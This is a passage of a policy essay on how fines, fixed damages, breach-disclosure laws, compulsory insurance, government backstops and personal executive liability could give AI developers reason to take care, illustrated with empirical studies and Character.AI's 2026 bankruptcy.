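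The GDPR applied to every German firm at once, so Ganglmair and colleagues had no unaffected firms for comparison. Still, the jump in disclosure was so large and sudden that the law almost certainly caused it. However, the change was in what firms wrote, and a firm can fully describe its use of personal data without changing that use. AI developers could likewise respond to SB 53 and the RAISE Act with long safety plans and little change in practice.

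### Larger fines and security staff in Britain

The threat of a fine for losing data should lead companies to spend more on security. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023) tested this in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, using two changes in the powers of the British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Until 2015 the ICO could impose a fine for a breach of the rules on electronic communications only if it proved that the breach had caused substantial damage or distress. Parliament then removed that requirement. In 2018 the maximum fine under data protection law rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

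The researchers used a database of nearly all British online job adverts, 6 to 9 million a year. They compared industries in which the ICO had acted against many firms with industries it had mostly left alone. Demand for cybersecurity skills grew at the same pace in both groups until 2015. In 2016–2018, the share of adverts asking for these skills rose by 26% in the heavily policed industries, relative to the others. In 2019–2020, after the maximum fine went up, the increase was 52%. Only about 1% of adverts asked for such skills in 2015, so these large percentage increases represent a small share of all adverts.

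Hiring kept rising after 2018 even though the ICO imposed fewer fines. The higher maximum fine may not explain all of the increase, because the 2018 law also required companies to report serious data breaches within 72 hours and brought in the rest of the GDPR. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the pollution studies, in which the chance of punishment usually mattered more than its size.

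The 26% increase is less certain because it is less robust when the comparison excludes manufacturing, and because the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, so companies could already expect larger fines. The 2015 change also dealt largely with unwanted calls and messages, which a company can stop without security experts.

Job adverts are only a first step towards better security, and the study doesn't measure whether companies suffered fewer breaches. But it is useful evidence that a threat can change spending even when regulators rarely carry it out. From 2012 to mid-2018 the ICO fined only about five businesses a year, while roughly 800 cases a year ended in advice or a request for a single corrective step.

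In the heavily policed industries, the stronger threat also lowered the entry rate of new firms by up to 12% and raised the closure rate by up to 13%. Firms with plenty of cash increased their security hiring most. Miller and colleagues found a similar imbalance across Europe and the United States, where the GDPR reduced weekly visits to the smallest tenth of affected websites by 21% after 18 months and to the largest tenth by 9%. Heavier penalties for AI developers could likewise favour the richest companies, unless the law exempts small ones, as both American AI statutes do.

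### An experiment with warning letters

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) gives stronger evidence about cause and effect because it reports a randomised experiment. The researchers scanned 1.3 million German websites and found that about one in eight used Google Analytics, a tool for studying visitors, without turning on a privacy setting. Without that setting, Google stored each visitor's full IP address, which German regulators considered a violation of the GDPR.

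The experiment covered 4,754 of these sites. The researchers sent letters or emails to most of the owners and nothing to a randomly chosen control group. Some messages described only a privacy problem, some added that the site was violating the GDPR, and some also mentioned fines of up to 4% of turnover.

| Message | Owners who fixed the fault within about a month |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Privacy problem | 30% |
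| Violation of the GDPR | 43% |
| Violation of the GDPR, with possible fines | 50% |

After two months and one reminder, 56.6% of the owners who received a message had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Most of the improvement came from telling owners about the problem and the law. Mentioning fines added about seven percentage points, even though the senders, two university research groups and a private citizen, could not fine anyone. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the sites that had become compliant had the fault again.

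Formal notices had no such effect at the American paper mills, perhaps because the managers already knew about their violations. In a survey after the German experiment, by contrast, nearly a fifth of the website owners said they hadn't known their site used Google Analytics.

The fault was also unusually easy to correct. Among the sites that became compliant after their owners used the researchers' online checking tool, the fastest quarter did so within about three minutes of the first check. Warnings about other faults have often had limited success, as Remme, Volkamer and Herrmann point out. Retraining an AI model costs far more than changing a setting on a website. And outsiders can't warn a developer about a fault that shows up only in the developer's own logs.

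### Fixed damages for losses nobody can prove

A person who sues for compensation usually has to prove a loss, which is difficult when a company has only exposed or misused data. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that fear or annoyance can count as damage under the GDPR, but only if the person shows that the feeling is real and that the violation caused it. DLA Piper reports that Ireland's Supreme Court has described the scope for significant awards in such cases as "very, very modest". Few lawyers would take such a case for a single client.

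Some American laws set the damages in advance. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to obtain written consent before they collect fingerprints, scans of faces and similar data. Each person affected can claim $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue under the act without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. The case concerned a 14-year-old boy whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for a season pass.

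The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues on the blog TeachPrivacy that private lawsuits are essential because public enforcement is often weak. Fixed damages make the last of the four steps much easier and make small claims worth bringing. In the earlier example, an AI tool overcharged five million borrowers by $20 each. A law that entitled each of them to $1,000 would attract many lawyers, but someone would still have to discover the overcharge and trace it to the tool.

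But a fixed sum matches the ideal payment only by luck. Under the 1/p rule, $1,000 is right for a $50 loss if the company has a 5% chance of paying, and for a $500 loss if the chance is 50%. The overcharged borrowers would together receive $5 billion for a $100 million loss, which is excessive unless the developer's chance of paying was 2% or less.

In Illinois, the possible awards grew far beyond any plausible harm. The hamburger chain White Castle had employees scan their fingerprints to use its computer system. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan without proper consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees, or nearly $1.8 million each. The court noted that judges could award less. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award for repeated scans of the same kind.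 At $1,000 each, White Castle would owe 9,500 people $9.5 million.

The US Supreme Court also restricted such claims in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), holding that people can't recover damages in federal court for a violation that caused them no concrete harm, even if a statute entitles them to a fixed sum. State courts may still allow these claims.

There is no controlled study of the Illinois law like the work on British fines or German websites, but companies changed some products. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users over a feature that recognised faces in photographs, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2021. That November the company said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It was also under pressure from regulators and the public, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive.

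A decision by Google in 2018 is more informative because it applied only to certain states. The company released a feature that matched users' selfies with faces in famous paintings, but withheld it in Illinois and Texas, apparently because of their biometric laws. Only the attorney general can sue under the Texas law, so private lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. Withholding the feature probably didn't protect anyone from serious harm, and the threat of large awards may have made Google more cautious than it needed to be.

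### Telling victims about a breach

Every American state requires companies to tell people when someone may have obtained their data in a breach. These laws can act as a deterrent, because a company that must announce its failures has more reason to prevent them. They can also reduce harm without deterring anyone, because victims who are warned can protect themselves, for example by blocking new loans in their name.

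Because states adopted breach disclosure laws in different years, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare identity theft reports before and after adoption. A 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect, as HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) reported. The published version, which used data from 2002 to 2009, found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws reduced identity theft overall by about 2%.

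The comparison may understate the benefit. A company that must warn customers in one state may warn customers everywhere, which would also protect people in states without a law. People who learn of a breach may also be more likely to report identity theft, which would hide some of the improvement.

However, a fall in identity theft doesn't show that companies became more careful, because the victims' own precautions could have produced it. Earlier research that Koutroumpis and colleagues cite suggests that companies hire few extra security staff after a breach, and that a breach often has little effect on a company's value. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of disclosure laws "far from settled". An average effect may also hide large differences between the laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later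 project that separates the laws by whom a company must inform, who can enforce the duty and how likely harm must be before the duty applies.

Disclosure counts are also inconclusive. European organisations reported an average of 443 breaches a day in the year to January 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. The increase could reflect more attacks, worse security or more honest reporting.

### Evidence of changed conduct

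The evidence that companies change their behavior is strongest for warnings about a specific fault, because Maass and colleagues chose the recipients at random. The British research is reasonable evidence that the threat of fines also changes what companies do, at least in hiring. Notification laws may have reduced identity theft a little, but nobody has shown that companies' precautions were responsible. The evidence on fixed damages and the largest GDPR fines is mostly a record of the sums awarded or imposed, plus a few product changes that may have had other causes.

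Almost all the measured improvements are in things that outsiders can observe, such as a website's code, a published policy or a job advert. These improvements give some reason to expect that AI developers under a similar threat would publish more, hire more safety staff and quickly make cheap repairs when outsiders point out faults. The studies provide much less evidence on whether developers would also prevent harms that only they can see.

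## Developers that cannot pay, and compulsory insurance

Every penalty discussed so far works only on a company that can pay it. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but its creditors usually can't take their homes or savings. Once a company owes more than it owns, a larger award costs the shareholders nothing extra. Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). As before, a developer that spends x on care and owes D when it has to pay minimises x + p·r(x)D. If its assets, A, are smaller than D, it pays only A, so it minimises x + p·r(x)A instead. Raising D further then has no effect on how much care it takes.

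Rare detection makes this problem much worse, because the 1/p rule requires the developer to pay H/p for a harm of size H. It can afford that only if H is no larger than p × A, where A is its assets. A developer with $2 billion in assets and a 5% chance of paying therefore never faces an expected penalty above $100 million. For a $1 billion harm, its incentive to take care is at most a tenth of what it should be, even though it could compensate the victims twice over.

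| Developer's assets | Largest harm it can be fully deterred from causing, p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | $250 million | $25 million |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

In the running example, a $2 million monitoring system halves a 10% yearly chance of harm. If only 5% of harms lead to payment (p = 0.05), the system is worth buying only for a developer with at least $800 million in assets to lose. A developer with less will skip it, whatever the court awards. If harms always led to payment, $40 million in assets would be enough. Shavell showed that this problem is somewhat smaller under negligence than under strict liability. In this example, negligence lowers the threshold at p = 0.05 to $400 million.

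Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm, and its victims would always win in court. Full insurance would cost at least $10 million a year. Without insurance, the owners' expected loss is 1% of $50 million, or $500,000 a year. Nearly all of the premium would buy protection for the victims, so the owners save money by not insuring.

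### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A developer's ability to pay can disappear quickly. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its founders, and much of the money went to buying out shareholders. The mother of the 14-year-old boy in Florida filed her lawsuit two months later.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. The operational problems alone would probably have bankrupted the company. Computing cost it $10 million a month in 2025,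 while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites 404 Media's reporting on the chief executive's court declaration.

The company then auctioned its assets. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app and the ongoing business with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash. Together, the bids equal about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation, or roughly six months of losses at its summer 2026 rate.

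The company has asked the court to approve the sales "free and clear" of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a buyer will take over the business without its old debts, except for any it accepts. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Smirks and Pangs offered in its opening bid to take on "certain liabilities". Creditors whose debts the buyer does not accept have to claim against whatever money the company has left. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first, and injured people share the remainder with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. The company's announcement of the auction results did not mention injury claims, and the court was not due to consider the sales until December 7.

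Families who sued early were in a stronger position. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in January 2026, and Google, a co-defendant that can easily afford to pay, joined the settlement. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. Families who come forward later may have only the bankrupt company to pursue. Bankruptcy courts set a deadline for claims, so someone who first connects an injury to the chatbot in 2028 will probably be too late. Delayed harms are therefore especially likely to go uncompensated when the developer is a young company.

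Character.AI made its product safer even while it was losing money. For instance, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots and added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources. A company that needs new investors or a buyer still has to avoid scandal, even if it has few assets for a court to take.

### How an insurer can make a developer careful

A legislature could forbid developers to release a powerful model unless they have insurance for, say, $1 billion of harm to other people. An insurer with that much of its own money at risk has several ways to influence a developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the main ones:

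- charging a higher premium for a riskier model
- monitoring the developer, for example by sending auditors
- requiring particular precautions as a condition of cover
- leaving the developer to pay the first part of any loss
- refusing to pay if the developer broke the terms of the policy
- refusing to insure the developer at all

Where insurance is compulsory, a developer that no insurer will cover can't release its model, so refusing cover is nearly as powerful as a regulator's refusal to grant a licence. Insurers can also pay for safety research and pass on precautions that have worked elsewhere.

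The danger of insurance is *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because an insurer will bear the loss. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it more than make up for this. Similarly, Shavell concluded in a 2005 article on compulsory insurance that requiring full cover gives a company the right incentive if insurers can observe how careful it is. If they can't, the requirement may make the company less careful than it was before. The state could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps their own money at risk but shuts out small companies that are safe.

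The details matter a great deal. Suppose the developer with $50 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion in harm could halve that chance with a $2 million monitoring system. The table shows how much monitoring would save the developer each year if damages are limited to compensation.

| Insurance | If victims always recover (p = 1) | If victims recover for one harm in twenty (p = 0.05) |
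|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | $0 | $0 |
| Full cover, premium equal to expected claims | $5 million | $250,000 |

When victims always recover, a premium that follows the risk gives the developer a reason to spend $2 million on monitoring, because doing so saves it $5 million on insurance. But when only one harm in twenty leads to payment, the insurer's expected payouts are a twentieth as large, and the discount for monitoring falls to $250,000. Insurance makes up for the developer's lack of money but not for the harms that go undetected.

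### Harms that never become claims

An insurer can't charge developers for the nineteen harms that are never traced to them, because it will never have to pay for those harms and a competitor could offer the same cover at a lower price. If a developer's coding assistant leaves security flaws in hospital software and nobody traces them to the developer, the flaws won't affect its premium.

Insurers may even have an interest in keeping harms hidden. In the example, suppose legal advice costing $100,000 a year would reduce p from 0.05 to 0.02, perhaps by keeping internal investigations out of victims' hands, and so save the insurer $300,000 a year in expected claims. Monitoring costs $2 million and saves the insurer only $250,000. An insurer that cares only about claims would recommend the legal advice over monitoring.

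Damage multipliers would in principle correct the premium. If courts awarded $20 billion for each $1 billion harm that came to light, expected claims would be $10 million a year, the same as the expected harm, and monitoring would again save the developer $5 million. But no insurer sells that much cover to one company. American courts would also have to impose most of the multiplier as punitive damages, and many states, including California and New York, bar insurers from paying these. The bans are meant to make wrongdoers pay the punitive damages themselves, but when a wrongdoer can't, the damages go unpaid. Weil's plan to charge developers for uninsurable risk through punitive damages faces the same obstacle, because it relies on insurance to cover those damages.

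An insurance mandate is therefore better suited to large, conspicuous accidents than to diffuse or untraceable harms. Unlike courts, though, insurers can examine a developer before anything goes wrong, and the developer has to cooperate if it wants cover. An insurer that finds a company keeps no logs could treat this as a sign of poor management and raise the premium. But the insurer gains from better logs only if they prevent more claims than they help victims to prove.

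### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

The best evidence that financial requirements reduce harm comes from Texas, where small oil companies used to go bankrupt and leave the state to plug their old wells. An unplugged well can leak oil, gas and salty water into drinking-water supplies. From 2001 Texas phased in a rule that every operator must post a bond, usually a promise from a specialist company to pay the state if the operator doesn't clean up. Many operators could previously pay a small annual fee instead. The bonds ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on the number of wells. Companies that issue bonds charge risky operators more and can demand collateral.

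In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied the effects of the change. About 6% of producers left the industry as soon as the rule applied to them. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Oil production fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of producers and did not change among the largest 20%. Operators abandoned wells without plugging them much less often, and also broke water-protection rules much less often. Because the rule reached operators at different times, Boomhower could separate its effect from that of the oil price, which affected them all.

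Part of the improvement came from driving out companies that had relied on bankruptcy to avoid their cleanup costs. Compulsory insurance might also drive out some AI developers, which would help if they were the dangerous ones. But the Texas bonds covered a duty that an inspector can check by visiting the well, so an operator that left one unplugged was much more likely to be caught than the developer of a flawed coding assistant.

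Underground fuel tanks are a closer match, because leaks can go unnoticed for years. American law requires petrol stations to show they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states set up public funds that covered the stations without charging more for dangerous tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, and station owners had to turn to private insurers, which charge more for older tanks and tanks with weaker leak protection.

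In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared leaks before and after the switch to private insurance with leaks in states that kept public funds. Private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. They estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, with benefits worth over $400 million.

This is good evidence that pricing matters, but because the comparison is between two kinds of insurance, it doesn't show that private insurance makes companies safer than having no insurance would. The data also count only leaks that came to light, so the true fall would be smaller if owners became less willing to report them. In a related article, Yin, Kunreuther and Alexander Pfaff (2011) explain why insurance might succeed where regulation had failed. Small stations could escape fines through bankruptcy, and regulators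 couldn't afford to inspect them all. An insurer that expected to pay for leaks had a stronger reason to inspect.

Tank insurers could predict leaks from simple facts such as a tank's age and whether it had a double wall. Nobody has a similarly reliable checklist for AI models. A new model may be more dangerous than an old one, and an insurer can't judge the danger from the developer's answers on a form.

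### When risk moves to companies with little to lose

Liability can make the judgment-proof problem worse by encouraging companies to move dangerous work into small firms. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied American industries that exposed workers to substances that cause disease many years later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Long delays make this strategy attractive because a small firm can close before anyone falls ill.

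Anna Alberini and David Austin compared toxic spills in American states with different liability laws and found that, under strict liability, small firms were responsible for a disproportionate share of spills. Stafford's hazardous-waste study, by contrast, found fewer serious violations in strict-liability states. Strict liability may well make companies that can pay damages more careful while pushing some of the riskiest work towards companies that cannot.

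A company can also limit what it would have to pay for harm by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder in parts of the country to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries seem to have invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, and their production did not increase.

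The lesson for AI is that liability should extend beyond the company whose name is on the app. A large technology company could fund a small developer, license its models and leave it to face the lawsuits. If the law made the larger company share the liability, as Google did voluntarily when it settled the Character.AI cases, this arrangement would be less attractive and victims would be more likely to collect damages. Such a rule could also discourage large companies from investing in new developers, and it would not address small developers without a wealthy backer, for which insurance or a bond is the more promising remedy.

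### Why cyber insurance did little for security

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent than insurance for fuel tanks, but a less encouraging one. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that more than two decades of cyber insurance have done little to reduce companies' exposure to attacks, largely because of a lack of information.

American companies had to disclose breaches of personal data, but they could usually keep other cyberattacks secret, and most did. Insurers therefore had few records from which to estimate how often attacks happened or what they cost, and those records soon went out of date because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

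Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. A more thorough inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. Insurers based premiums mostly on a company's revenue and industry rather than its security, so a company that spent more on security often got no discount.

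Insurers learned little about which precautions worked, even from their own claims. After an attack, insurers supplied lawyers to run the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case a future plaintiff obtained the record. Leaving the safeguards unrecorded helped companies limit their liability, but it also lost information that might have prevented the next attack.

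Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with many AI risks, perhaps in a worse form, because victims and their insurers may never learn that an AI system was involved. They make an exception for visible and frequent accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, on which insurers can collect good data. For other AI risks, they would start with compulsory reporting, like that in California's SB 53, to give insurers and governments information they can use.

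Their argument is strongest for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI tools, because an insurer can't afford to examine each one closely. It is weaker for the leading developers, because there are only a handful of them and a policy large enough to matter would justify sending in a team of engineers. Competition between insurers would still be a problem if a developer could choose the one that asked the fewest questions.

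### The market for AI insurance

AI developers can't yet buy nearly enough insurance to cover the worst harms. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that can qualify a harm as catastrophic under SB 53. If the chance of having to pay for a harm were 5%, the policy would add at most $15 million to what OpenAI and its insurers together could expect to pay for it.

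According to the same report, OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money for claims and had discussed creating a *captive*, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can be a sensible way to save for routine losses, but it adds no outside money unless it buys further insurance elsewhere, and its managers work for the company they are supposed to check.

Some insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If a clinic's chatbot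 gives a patient dangerous advice, the clinic's insurer might not pay, and the developer's terms of service may protect the developer.

Other insurers see an opportunity in covering AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies that pay for losses when an AI tool performs badly. Insurers at the Lloyd's of London market back these policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Such policies could generate useful data, but they are designed for businesses that use AI tools or sell AI agents, whose risks are very different from the risk of a catastrophe caused by a leading model.

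A developer that has bought general liability insurance can still find that it is not covered when it is sued. Meta's insurers went to court in Delaware over whether they had to pay for its defence against claims that its social media products harm users. Meta sued in California, but in May 2025 a federal court there gave priority to the Delaware case. Clyde & Co's *Navigating the first-instance Judgments in Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reported that the dispute was still undecided in December 2025. The law firm expects insurers to keep contesting claims based on public nuisance, a broad harm to the community, because liability policies typically cover bodily injury. The state lawsuits against OpenAI, which rest on consumer protection law, could lead to similar disputes.

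### A mandate limited to catastrophes

Trout proposes an insurance mandate meant to avoid the failures of cyber insurance. It would apply to a few leading developers and cover only catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. A single specialised insurer, preferably a *mutual* (owned by its policyholders), would provide the cover. Developers could not use a captive that insured only its owner. Trout has a professional interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company did not fund the research.

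Trout limits the insurance requirement to catastrophes on the view that insurance can add most there. Customers already avoid products that often hurt them, which gives developers a reason to fix everyday faults. Bystanders have no such influence. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have protected itself from OpenAI's agents by refusing to buy OpenAI's products. Trout also thinks that developers racing for market share are likely to neglect safety research that partly benefits their rivals, and that young companies led by optimistic founders tend to underestimate rare disasters.

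A single insurer would not need to compete for customers by asking fewer questions. It would also hold all the incident data and could afford to hire specialists who understand the models. Trout's design also fits what is known about the chance that a developer will have to pay for harm, since people notice catastrophes. But they might still fail to trace one to a developer. For example, if terrorists used an AI system to help make a biological weapon, investigators might not discover the system's role in the outbreak.

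A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to watch one another, because each would help to pay for the others' disasters. This works only if the mutual charges each developer according to its risk. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and a precaution that costs one of them $2 million would reduce the group's expected losses by $5 million. That developer would save only $1 million, so it would lose money by taking the precaution. If its own premium fell by the full $5 million, it would come out $3 million ahead.

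A mutual insurer owned by rival developers would find it difficult to decide who deserves a lower premium. The largest developers might set standards that suit their own methods and keep newcomers out. Developers would also have to let the insurer's auditors see valuable technical secrets. A government could reduce these problems by putting independent directors in charge of the mutual and giving rejected developers a right of appeal. A mutual of five developers with similar models would also spread risk poorly, because one unexpected weakness might affect them all at once.

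There has never been an AI catastrophe from which to calculate a premium, so the most common objection to any such scheme is that nobody can price the risk. Insurers do sometimes cover disasters with little history by modelling how they could happen, and a premium that is wrong on average can still reward the right precautions. A premium that is too high or too low is less harmful than one that doesn't change when the developer improves its safeguards. For example, if an insurer overestimates a developer's risk by a factor of two but correctly judges that better containment would halve it, the developer will have more than enough reason to improve containment.

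Another concern is that a legislature might treat insurance as a substitute for safety rules. Trout points out that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter regulation of the activities they cover because it reduces their claims. But they can also lobby for limits on liability, which reduce claims without making anyone safer. The pollution evidence suggests keeping inspections and penalties in place alongside an insurance mandate, since neither the insurer nor the developer will worry much about harms that lead to no claim.

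### A government backstop

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring a risk that private companies can't cover alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry private liability insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

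The second layer gives every operator a stake in the safety of the others. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry created its own inspection body, and the mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves has used that body's ratings when setting premiums. However, the accident led to only about $71 million in liability payments, and operators have never had to contribute to the second layer, so the system has not been tested by a catastrophe.

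The cap on liability would be a serious weakness if a government copied it for AI, because a developer that owes nothing above $16 billion has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Bankruptcy already creates such a limit, but an official cap would also protect developers rich enough to pay more. Free government cover has a similar effect to a flat premium, because the developer receives the benefit however careless it is.

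A government could instead charge for the cover. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee based on the risk of losses too large for private insurers. Suppose a model carries a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The fee would equal the expected loss of $100 million a year, and a precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million a year. A private policy that covered only the first $10 billion would have expected claims of $1 million a year, so the same precaution would reduce the premium by $500,000.

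The developer pays the fee before any harm occurs, so its incentive doesn't depend on victims discovering the harm, tracing it or collecting damages. The fee is therefore one of the few financial incentives that could work even when p is close to zero. A government could extend the fee to smaller hidden harms by checking samples of a developer's logs and charging for the harms it expects to remain undiscovered. Private insurers can't do this in a competitive market.

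Setting the fee requires the same kind of uncertain estimate as Weil's punitive damages. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, and score them with a method that rewards answers which prove more common than the respondents predicted. This is meant to encourage honesty when nobody can check the right answer, but it may not work well if the respondents know one another and share an interest in keeping the fee low. The government would also need to see how each developer tests and contains its models, since a developer that can hide a dangerous model can avoid paying for its risk.

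## Making executives personally liable

A company pays the damages and insurance premiums, but individuals decide how much care it takes. A chief executive who cuts short a safety test may collect a bonus for an early release and lose little if the company later has to pay for any resulting harm. Personal liability gives executives something of their own to lose.

### When company liability is not enough

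If a company pays for all the harm it causes and has full control over its managers, personal liability adds little, because the company will reward careful managers and punish careless ones. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which the company's control is weaker. A worker can lower the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. This prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But the most the company can do after an accident is withhold the worker's pay of about $32,000. Cutting the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth only about $970 to the worker, so the worker doesn't take care.

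If the state can also fine the worker $100,000, taking care becomes worth about $4,000 to the worker, who then takes care. The company has to raise wages slightly to make up for the risk of a fine, but its expected yearly cost per worker still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also subtract the worker's fine from the company's damages, so that their combined payments equal the harm.

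The worst a company can do to an employee is often to dismiss them, which is a mild penalty for someone with other job offers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered him a job within days, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him in less than a week.

Personal liability also helps when the company can't pay a judgment, because such a company has little reason to discipline anyone for a harm that will cost it almost nothing extra. A claim against individuals can reach money that has already left the company. For example, the Florida mother who sued Character.AI also sued its two founders, and much of Google's payment had gone to shareholders long before the bankruptcy.

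Delayed harms create a similar gap. The executive who approved a flawed coding assistant may have left by the time a thief exploits the flaw. The company can't then cut the executive's pay unless it held some back. The state can still pursue a former executive, although American prosecutors usually have only five years to charge a federal crime.

### How large a personal penalty must be

Personal liability is weak against hidden harms for the same reason as company liability. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets is considering the $2 million monitoring system, which lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 5%. The chief executive owns 10% of the shares, and the state punishes the chief executive whenever the company has to pay. At p = 0.05, monitoring saves the company only $125,000 a year, so the chief executive's share of the net cost is $187,500. Monitoring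 also lowers the chief executive's yearly chance of punishment by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth that cost to the chief executive only if the punishment is at least as bad as losing $75 million. If p were 0.5, a punishment equivalent to losing $3 million would be enough.

The main economic argument for prison is that few people can pay $75 million. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) describe prison as a possible second-best option when a person's wealth or a legal limit keeps fines too low. Because prison is expensive for society, Polinsky and Shavell would threaten it only for people who fail to take reasonable care. If courts apply that standard accurately, the threat can deter carelessness while hardly anyone goes to prison. Polinsky and Shavell would keep strict liability for the company, so that its prices reflect the harm its products cause.

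The threat of personal liability can also make people too cautious. A safety manager who owns no shares pays none of the cost of monitoring. Even a modest personal penalty might lead that manager to insist on a $20 million system that prevents only $5 million of expected harm. The risk that a court will wrongly find a careful manager negligent adds to the incentive to overspend.

### Who pays after a settlement

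Companies often promise to cover their managers' legal costs and damages (an *indemnity*) and buy directors' and officers' insurance. If these cover everything, the manager loses no money, and the company or its insurer pays the penalty instead. Polinsky and Shavell would allow such arrangements as long as the company and the manager together pay for the full harm, because they would then pay for any harm caused by taking less care. This condition fails when most harms go unpunished.

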